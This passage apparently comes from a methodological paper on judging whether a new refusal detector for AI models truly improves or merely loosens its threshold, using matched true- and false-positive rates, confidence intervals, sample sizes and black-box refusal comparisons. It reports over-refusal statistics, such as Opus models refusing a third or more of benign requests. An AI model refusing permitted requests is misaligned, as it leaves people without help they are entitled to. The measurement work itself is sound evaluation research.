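The whole interval in the second column must also lie on one side of the margin. If it doesn't, the evaluator can report a real gain and leave open whether the gate is also looser. A small gain can satisfy both the first and third rows, in which case it is sensible to report a real but negligible improvement. If FPR at the matched TPR clearly rose, the detector got worse and any fall in false alarms came from loosening. "Threshold effect" here includes scores that drifted past an unchanged threshold, as in Shire and Kim's frozen probes.

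The verdict for the invented data set is "both". If the new detector had instead flagged 712 harmless prompts at the matched rate, the gain would have been 0.4 points, with an interval of roughly −4 to +5. That is inside the margin, so the verdict would have been a threshold effect.

With a tenth of the prompts and the same percentages, the verdict would be undecided. The interval for the gain would run from −2.5 to 23.7 points, and the interval for the fall in TPR from 1.3 to 9.3 points. Many studies in this field have a few hundred prompts or fewer, so this verdict should be common.

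The same problem arises within prompt groups. With as much disagreement as in the example, an evaluator needs nearly 800 harmful test prompts in each group to show that TPR is equal to within two percentage points, even if the observed rates are identical. With fewer prompts, the evaluator can set a wider margin in advance or report the group as undecided.

### When only refusals are visible

Outsiders testing a commercial model usually see only whether it refused, so they can't move its threshold. Sometimes they can loosen the old system another way, such as by changing a moderation setting or the strength of steering. They can run the old system at several settings, find the one that refuses as many harmful prompts as the new system, and compare over-refusal there. If the target rate falls between two settings, they can match it by switching randomly between them in the right proportion.

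Without such a setting, it helps to compare decisions on individual prompts as well as totals. If the threshold moves while the scores stay the same, or the scores shift but keep their order, decisions change in only one direction, so a looser gate releases some prompts and flags no new ones. If the new system answers some prompts the old one refused but reliably refuses others the old one answered, a threshold shift alone can't explain the change.

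The reverse doesn't hold, as the Opus models show. When Weidener and colleagues took the majority answer over five trials, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. A stricter threshold on the same scores would produce this pattern, but so would a new detector that happened to score these prompts higher.

Repeated trials are necessary because models answer somewhat randomly. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, six trials changed, three in each direction, but the majority answer to every question stayed the same. An evaluator who asked each question only once could have mistaken those changes for evidence of a new detector.

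If both refusal rates fell, the evaluator can ask how unusual the old detector would have to be for a threshold shift to explain it. In the invented data set, an outsider would see only that refusals of harmful prompts fell from 95.1% to 89.8% and refusals of harmless ones from 36.0% to 15.5%. Let s again be the spread of harmful scores relative to harmless ones. Loosening the old gate until it refused 89.8% of harmful prompts would give an over-refusal rate of

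Φ(−0.359 − 0.385 · s)

where −0.359 is z(0.36), and 0.385 is the fall in z from 95.1% to 89.8%. With equal spreads this is 22.9%, and with an s of 1.5 it is 17.5%. To reach 15.5%, s would have to be about 1.7.

Whether that is implausible depends on the gate. ALTSTEER's operating points at thresholds of −0.1 and 0 imply an s of nearly 4, although its scores may not be normally distributed. Unless the outsider knows something about the scores, they have to leave the verdict in this example undecided, even though the full data showed a real gain.

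Comparing refusal rates also requires testing both systems by the same route. Weidener and colleagues used Anthropic's interface in May 2026 and found that Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the benign requests. In August, Mahato sent the same benign requests through Google's cloud service with a different system prompt, and the provider refused 21 of 47, or 44.7%. The interface, the system prompt or an updated filter could explain the difference. An outsider who tested the old system by one route and the new system by another could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of an intervention.
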